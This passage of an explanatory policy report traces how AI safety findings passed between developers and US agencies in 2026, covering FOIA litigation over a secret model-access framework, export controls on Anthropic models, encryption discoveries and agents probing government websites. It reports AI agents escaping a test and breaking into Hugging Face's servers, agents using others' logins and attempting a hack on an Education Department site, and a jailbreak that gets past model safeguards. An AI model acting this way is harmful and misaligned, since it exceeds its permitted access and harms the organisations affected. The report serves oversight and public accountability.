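| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authority with Justice Department lawyers | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
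| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners may use a covered model before release | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The list contains no terms for GOLD EAGLE. Companies may be taking part without signing anything, or another body may hold the terms. Protect Democracy did not sue the NSA, CISA or NIST, so any agreements and test results held only by those agencies would not have turned up in the search.

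The framework is also surprisingly short, at seven pages. The June order called for six kinds of requirements on access and a way to choose trusted partners, which leaves about one page for each. The details may well be in separate agreements with each developer. If so, publishing the framework would answer fewer questions than the critics hope.

### The grounds for refusal

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified. The government claimed that releasing the records "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

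This is hard to reconcile with what officials said in August. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that the White House had acknowledged the framework was not classified. Only the benchmarks and the threshold for a covered model were supposed to be secret, and Protect Democracy did not ask for those.

Officials may have classified the framework later. The 2009 order on classified information lets them classify a document after someone has requested it, as long as the government has not officially made it public. But a senior official has to take part in or direct the decision, one document at a time. The framework may also have been partly classified from the start, for instance because it mentions the threshold. The government would then normally have to release the rest, but it told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate any part for release.

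If the whole framework is now classified, a developer's employees would need a clearance and a need-to-know to read the rules for handling their own company's model. So would a federal scientist who wanted to know whether she could ask for a result.

Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps from the public. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber threat information that companies share with the government. The Act is an odd fit for a policy the government wrote itself. It fits the messages about trusted partners a little better, since companies supplied the names, but a list of customers is not obviously information about a threat.

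The same law has its own rules on which agencies see what a company shares. Technical details of a cyber threat sent through Homeland Security's automated system go to a fixed group of agencies, including Commerce, Energy and Defense. If officials think the 2015 act covers what developers provide under the framework, they may have to explain whether those rules apply too.

Exemption 4, for confidential business information, is a stronger reason to withhold the messages. A developer would not want its rivals to see which banks and software companies were due to get its product first.

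Exemption 5 protects advice and discussion inside the government, including advice to the president and advice from lawyers. The draft order fits that description well, but the framework does not, because it is a finished policy that the White House has shared with companies. In 2013 a judge on the same court rejected a similar claim for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign development, in *Center for Effective Government v. State Department*, partly because the government had distributed it widely among its agencies. That ruling does not bind other judges, and more people had probably seen the directive than have seen the framework.

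The draft order is the only record the government found on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If the judge agrees that Exemption 5 covers it, Protect Democracy could win the rest of the case and still not learn the legal basis.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November. If Protect Democracy keeps contesting the refusal, the judge can read the records privately before deciding. Judges usually defer to the government on whether a leak would harm national security, but they can check whether officials followed the rules for classifying a document.

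### Should the framework be secret?

The White House has argued that some parts of the tests need to stay secret and could involve classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. An official said in August that the White House would not necessarily make unclassified material public either.

The June order does not require the government to publish the framework, and officials don't normally publish every unclassified document they write. But once someone requests a record under FOIA, officials need an exemption to withhold it, and reluctance to publicize the record is not an exemption.

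The government has a better case for hiding the names of the trusted partners. If the list included a small company that makes software for hospitals, a foreign spy who wanted to steal the model might find that company much easier to break into than OpenAI. Criminals could also use the list to see which hospitals' suppliers had not had a chance to fix their software with the model.

Protect Democracy replied that it wanted only the unclassified procedures, participants and terms. It argued that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that without the selection criteria nobody can tell whether the government is choosing trusted partners out of favouritism. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) added that the administration had already retaliated against AI companies that restricted how their technology could be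 used.

Others were more worried about competition. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that smaller and open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to big companies, and that the coalition thought secrecy would entrench the largest developers. A small developer whose model turned out to be unusually good at hacking would have to approach the government without knowing what it was agreeing to.

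In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent groups published detailed reports about it within six weeks. Protect Democracy also argued that those groups can't tell whether the government's review looks for this kind of failure, so they may repeat its work or miss something the review also misses.

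This seems right, but publishing the framework might not reveal much about what the tests look for. That probably depends mainly on the benchmark, which is classified and which Protect Democracy did not request. The framework would be more useful for finding out who may see a result and what they may do with it.

### Holding models back from Britain

The US government can also limit what reaches its allies. Politico reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were asked to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them.

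Officials normally keep information from foreign governments by marking documents, for instance with NOFORN. Such markings don't stop the company from sending a model to London. Asking the company to wait keeps the British testers from producing a finding, at least for a while.

The request is consistent with Protect Democracy's reading of the June order, which is that it offers the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to anyone else. A foreign government might still get a model early as a trusted partner. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any would qualify, and Britain did not respond to Axios's questions.

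Politico described a request, but developers may not feel free to refuse. On 12 June BIS sent Anthropic a directive under its export control powers, and Anthropic suspended access to two models worldwide within 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy. BIS lifted the controls on 30 June, but the episode might still lead companies to take the next request from Washington seriously.

The NSA has sensible reasons to test a model first. Fewer copies of an unprotected model would circulate, and the NSA could decide which results to classify before another government published similar ones. The British institute has published its findings before, including jointly with its US counterpart. The NSA might also want time to learn what a model can do before any other intelligence service does, even a friendly one.

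But the delay could deprive the US of useful information. The British institute is far better funded than CAISI and has shared test results with it before. If British testers have to wait 30 days and the developer releases the model a week later, they have a week to find what the Americans missed.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the accord

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). By early November the White House said Trump had formally established it.

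It is unclear what the Force receives from developers. Clayton may not need them to send it anything, because as Director of National Intelligence he already oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and could ask the NSA for its findings. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on national security, also directed the Director of National Intelligence, among other officials, to form partnerships with AI companies. He could not automatically share classified results with the rest of the Force, since each member would need a clearance and a need-to-know.

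One of the administration's jobs is to follow up on the accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force, presumably the Super Intelligence Force, met the companies to set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* listed them:

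| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

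None of these milestones requires a company to tell an agency anything. Suppose an auditor discovers in January that a developer's agent has been reading files on another company's servers undetected. The internal team and the board committee would presumably find out. CAISI and the NSA would find out if the developer followed their voluntary guidance on reporting such incidents, and CISA might find out if another law required a report.

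The accord could also give more people outside the government access to sensitive findings. An auditor who checks whether a model is safe may have to read the same dangerous transcripts that government testers see. If the transcripts are unclassified, the auditor's contract with the developer would probably restrict further sharing more than federal rules would.

The companies at the December meeting were SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five developers with announced CAISI agreements in May. The accord gives them new duties to check their own models, but its milestones don't provide for sharing the results with CAISI. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but was not at the meeting.

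### What CAISI and TRAINS do now

CAISI still has agreements with developers, and in October it was still asking companies to report incidents with AI agents. But its leadership has been unsettled. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has also served as acting director. Other staff have left.

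In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on models. CAISI still had not resumed publishing them when the Associated Press wrote about it in November.

By then, under the informal arrangement, staff were supposed to report to a White House office. This could speed up a warning. If CAISI discovers that an unreleased model can shut down a hospital's network, an official who works near the president can call the developer and CISA the same day. The same official could also tell CAISI to keep the finding to itself, and because the arrangement is informal, there might be no record of the instruction. The acting director, who also runs a large scientific agency, has little time to dispute it.

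It is harder to establish what TRAINS does under the new arrangements, because NIST's May description of the group predates the framework. The NSA and CISA belong to TRAINS and also helped to develop the new scheme, so they could bring a finding from one to the other if the developer's terms and the secrecy rules allowed it. NIH does not have both roles, so a virologist there would depend on CAISI, or on a taskforce colleague from another agency, to tell her that a model submitted for its hacking skills had also turned out to be good at biology.

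## Findings of 2026 traced from company to agency

Enough is public about a few findings from 2026 to trace them part of the way through the government. Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in sensitive government systems. Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards on another Anthropic model. AI companies privately disclosed discoveries about encryption, and OpenAI told federal agencies that its agents had probed their websites. It is unclear whether CAISI received any of these findings.

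### Mythos and the government's own systems

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate banking committee hearing that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

Later that month an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, saying that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on a testing exercise and that Mythos had identified certain weaknesses in highly sensitive and secure government systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

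An attacker who finds a weakness must still reach the system and exploit it without being detected. Classified networks are usually cut off from the internet, so an attacker might first need someone inside the building. The two accounts also differ in scale, since Warner spoke of almost all classified systems and the official only of "certain" vulnerabilities.

Warner's and the official's accounts don't flatly contradict each other, because the official did not rule out that Mythos got into some systems later. Warner may have lost the distinction when shortening a longer explanation from Rudd. The official's account is probably more precise, but officials have a reason to play down an embarrassing result. Neither account appears to rest on a published document.

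The exercise was part of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic works with technology companies and others to secure critical software. So it did not depend on the government's early-access scheme, whose rules the White House finished only in August. The intelligence agencies took part, so nobody had to decide whether to send them the finding. If Warner named his source correctly, the head of the NSA knew by 11 June. The official did not say which agencies took part, or whether the people who run the affected systems got the details.

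Officials could easily have classified those details, because they concern weaknesses in the government's own networks. If they did, Anthropic's staff would need clearances and a need-to-know to read the results. The company may therefore know less than the agencies about what its model found.

Warner is also the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which receives classified briefings, so he may have heard about the exercise there. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in a hearing. An NSA employee who told a reporter the same thing could have been in serious trouble. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment to the Associated Press. It is not publicly known whether anyone has repaired the weaknesses.

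### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The day after Warner spoke, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying technology, but Fable has extra safeguards that make it suitable for the public. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, presumably because it could not reliably check each user's nationality.

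The government's stated reason was that a "trusted partner" had found a jailbreak that would give Fable's users the abilities of Mythos. It did not cite the testing exercise. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. The Lowyat.NET article *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* cites a Financial Times report that other companies had also raised concerns.

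Amazon works closely with Anthropic, and its cloud business had earlier helped prepare Claude for government use. It is not public which agency Amazon told first, or whether it told Anthropic before it told the government. BIS sent the directive, but it could have heard about the jailbreak from another agency or the White House.

It is also unclear how much evidence Anthropic received. The company knew the government was worried about a jailbreak. It reviewed the matter and reported only a few relatively minor software flaws, none of which could defeat the safeguards on its own, according to Lowyat.NET. Gold reports that Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said other public models had similar ones. The company said publicly that the concern did not justify the government's response.

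A developer's engineers can repeat a jailbreak and check whether a fix works if they can see exactly what the tester typed. When they know only that a jailbreak exists, they have to guess which of many possible tricks the government means, and the two sides may end up arguing about different ones.

The institute had been the main channel for such warnings to developers until Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum, one week before the directive. Public accounts do not show whether CAISI tried to settle the problem with Anthropic before BIS acted.

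More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the directive. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it, and that the directive took useful tools away from defenders. This is a fair objection to the directive, but it doesn't settle whether Amazon's finding was correct, because a jailbreak can be real even if it adds little to what attackers can get from other models.

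The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). The letter did not restore access to Fable 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. It did so after a review of national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

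Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to ensure "alignment across the US Government". Other agencies had therefore probably seen at least some of the evidence, but he did not name any. He used the word "approve" even though Trump had specified ten days before the directive that his early-access scheme did not authorise compulsory approval of new models. Export controls are a separate power, and BIS had used them to much the same effect.

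In return, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic promised to do more to find and fix security risks, work with officials on security for these and future models, and notify the government of malicious activity involving its models. An unnamed source said the company had also added a safeguard against the techniques for getting around Fable's protections. Commerce kept the right to bring back the licensing requirements if Anthropic broke its commitments.

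Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity could matter long after the original jailbreak. Developers usually decide whether to tell the government that a customer has misused a model, but Anthropic now risks losing foreign customers if it stays silent. The reported terms do not identify the agency that will receive these warnings. If Anthropic warns Commerce about a customer who is trying to break into power stations, Commerce staff will still have to think to forward the warning to CISA and the Energy Department.

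### Discoveries about encryption

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The three bodies had consulted the companies and judged that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

The statement's signatories did not specify who had checked the mathematics. The NSA seems most likely, since making and breaking codes is central to its work. NIST did not sign the statement, although it writes the encryption standards that the government wants everyone to adopt. Its experts may still have helped with the assessment, but the statement does not mention them.

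The NSA issued its own, more alarming statement that day, saying the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters said in its report in Hindustan Times, *‘Do not ignore this’*, that it could not reconcile the two statements.

They may answer different questions, as Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argued in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*. Foreign governments can collect encrypted messages today and keep them until they can read them. A diplomatic cable from 2026 might still do damage in 2040, so it needs stronger encryption now even if nobody can break current encryption for another ten years. This reading fits the NSA's advice, which was mainly for operators of classified and military networks.

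#### Which companies, and which discoveries

The government has not named the companies. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official told the Wall Street Journal the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published that week. The official declined to say who had made the discovery behind the warning.

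*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that unpublished work by both OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning. Two people familiar with the disclosures told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites, email and online banking. These claims come from unnamed sources, but they are consistent with the government's calmer statement.

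On 30 November, Anthropic released four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some newer encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers, after showing drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) quotes the company as saying the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice.

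Publishing made sense in that case because other researchers could check the work and attackers would gain very little. There is much more reason to keep the details of the private discoveries secret, because they concern some encryption that people already use. The same company could reasonably have treated the two findings differently.

#### The terms of secrecy

The confidentiality terms for the private disclosures are not public. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. According to *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026), the NSA and the companies had neither confirmed nor denied the report by 4 December.

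Faisal, citing The Information, wrote that in mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI systems on mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". It is unclear whether the NSA had contacted the company by then.

The law may help explain why the NSA would make a request rather than classify the research, since the government does not obviously own or control a proof that OpenAI's model wrote on OpenAI's computers. The NSA has more control over its own work. It has reportedly spent months using AI to test encryption standards, and keeps the results closely guarded.

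A good reason to keep the team small is that a method of breaking widely used encryption would be extremely valuable to a thief, and AI companies have not always kept intruders out. But the NSA could also read foreign messages by exploiting a weakness that nobody else knew about. If it oversaw most of the people who understood the weakness, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the agency was getting it fixed as fast as it could.

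#### Who else learned of them

Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Oracle received a partial briefing and asked the government for more detail, according to Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), which relied on other press reports. These companies would have to replace the encryption in their products. They joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a public statement urging organisations to adopt the newer standards as soon as possible.

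Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that the company had been "briefed on something" but said he couldn't give all the details yet, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. This suggests that he had accepted some limit on what he could say, but he did not explain whether he had agreed to it with the government or with another company.

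Many federal officials probably learned even less. The NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several encryption methods that the government had not approved for such networks, but it did not publish the discoveries behind these instructions. The operators were to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

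Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds* that the guidance did not say anyone had broken these methods. A network manager can follow it without learning a dangerous secret, and a long list of methods gives an attacker little idea which one to study. But the manager can't tell which method to replace first. If she has the staff to upgrade only a third of her systems before the summer, she may upgrade the wrong ones.

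At their 3 December meeting on the White House accord, officials and the signatory companies reaffirmed that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Meta and Nvidia attended, although neither was among the eight companies in the joint statement on encryption. They may have seen the evidence or only accepted the government's judgement.

### OpenAI's agents on government websites

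On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. The agents had used public information from the Census Bureau and from two websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. OpenAI found no sign that they had reached nonpublic SEC information or changed the SEC's systems, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026).

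Even so, some of the behaviour was worrying. The agents used login details they found online to reach the Census data, and posted public SEC data on another website, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. Census data may be harmless, but an agent that uses someone else's login to get it might do the same on a website that holds secret data.

In a separate investigation, Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department said it had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. OpenAI was still investigating.

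Transluce also found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at government websites in five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. An agency that found the same activity in its own records might not know which developer to contact, and a developer cannot notify anyone about an AI agent it does not recognise as its own.

#### Whom OpenAI told, and when

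OpenAI told CNN that it had notified the agencies, but CNN's report gives no dates. The agencies did not immediately respond to CNN's questions. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, the notices were part of a wider review in which OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about its models' behaviour as it found new cases.

The company notified an organisation if a model might have got around the organisation's security controls, made an online service harder to use, or otherwise harmed its website through unwanted behaviour. The company pointed out that a notice did not necessarily mean there had been a security incident. It generally withheld the organisations' names but left them free to identify themselves.

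Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked. Some of the delay may have come before the company knew there was anything to report. In a similar case, its agents probed an Australian government website in June, but it learned of this only in August. The US cases also happened over the summer, but without the dates it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI took days or months to warn each agency after it found out.

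Separate notices to each website's owner also don't show a pattern across agencies. The SEC can check its own systems, but it can't tell from its notice that similar agents were trying to get into the Education Department. CISA would be the natural agency to combine the notices. Federal agencies generally have to report security incidents to it, but they might not report an agent that only read public pages. It is not public whether OpenAI told CISA directly.

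The government had some reason to expect this kind of problem. In *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, DiMolfetta (2026) noted that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might break into government systems unintentionally. But the NSA, CISA and NIST did not publish their guidance on reporting such incidents until October. Under that guidance, a company should voluntarily report control incidents to CAISI and the NSA. An agent's use of a stranger's login might well count as a control incident, though reading a public web page probably would not.

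The public learned of the episode when OpenAI disclosed it and The New York Times reported Transluce's findings on the same day. Transluce had found some of its evidence on the open web and taken it to OpenAI, so in at least some cases OpenAI was learning about its agents from outsiders.

### The cases compared

| | Mythos exercise | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive | Encryption discoveries | Government websites |
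|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the finding | Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, using Mythos | Amazon, according to CNN | OpenAI and Anthropic, according to unnamed sources | OpenAI and, separately, Transluce |
| First agency to learn of it | Intelligence agencies that took part; names not public | Not public | Not public | Not public; OpenAI says it notified the agencies |
| When the first agency learned | Not public, but before 11 June if Warner's account is right | Not public, but by 12 June | Not public, but by 2 December | Not public |
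| Who else learned of it | The head of the NSA and Senator Warner, by Warner's account; others not public | Commerce, which issued the directive; others not public | The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office; several technology companies received a briefing | Not public |
| Confidentiality terms | Not public | Not public | Not public | OpenAI generally withholds names; any terms with agencies not public |
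| What followed | Not public | Anthropic disabled both models; Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic made security commitments | Agencies urged faster upgrades; the NSA reportedly asked two companies to pause research | The Education Department found no effect on its systems; OpenAI continued its review |
| How it became public | Warner's remark at a hearing, then an unnamed official | Anthropic's announcement; CNN later named Amazon | Two official statements, then press reports citing unnamed sources | The New York Times, Transluce and OpenAI |
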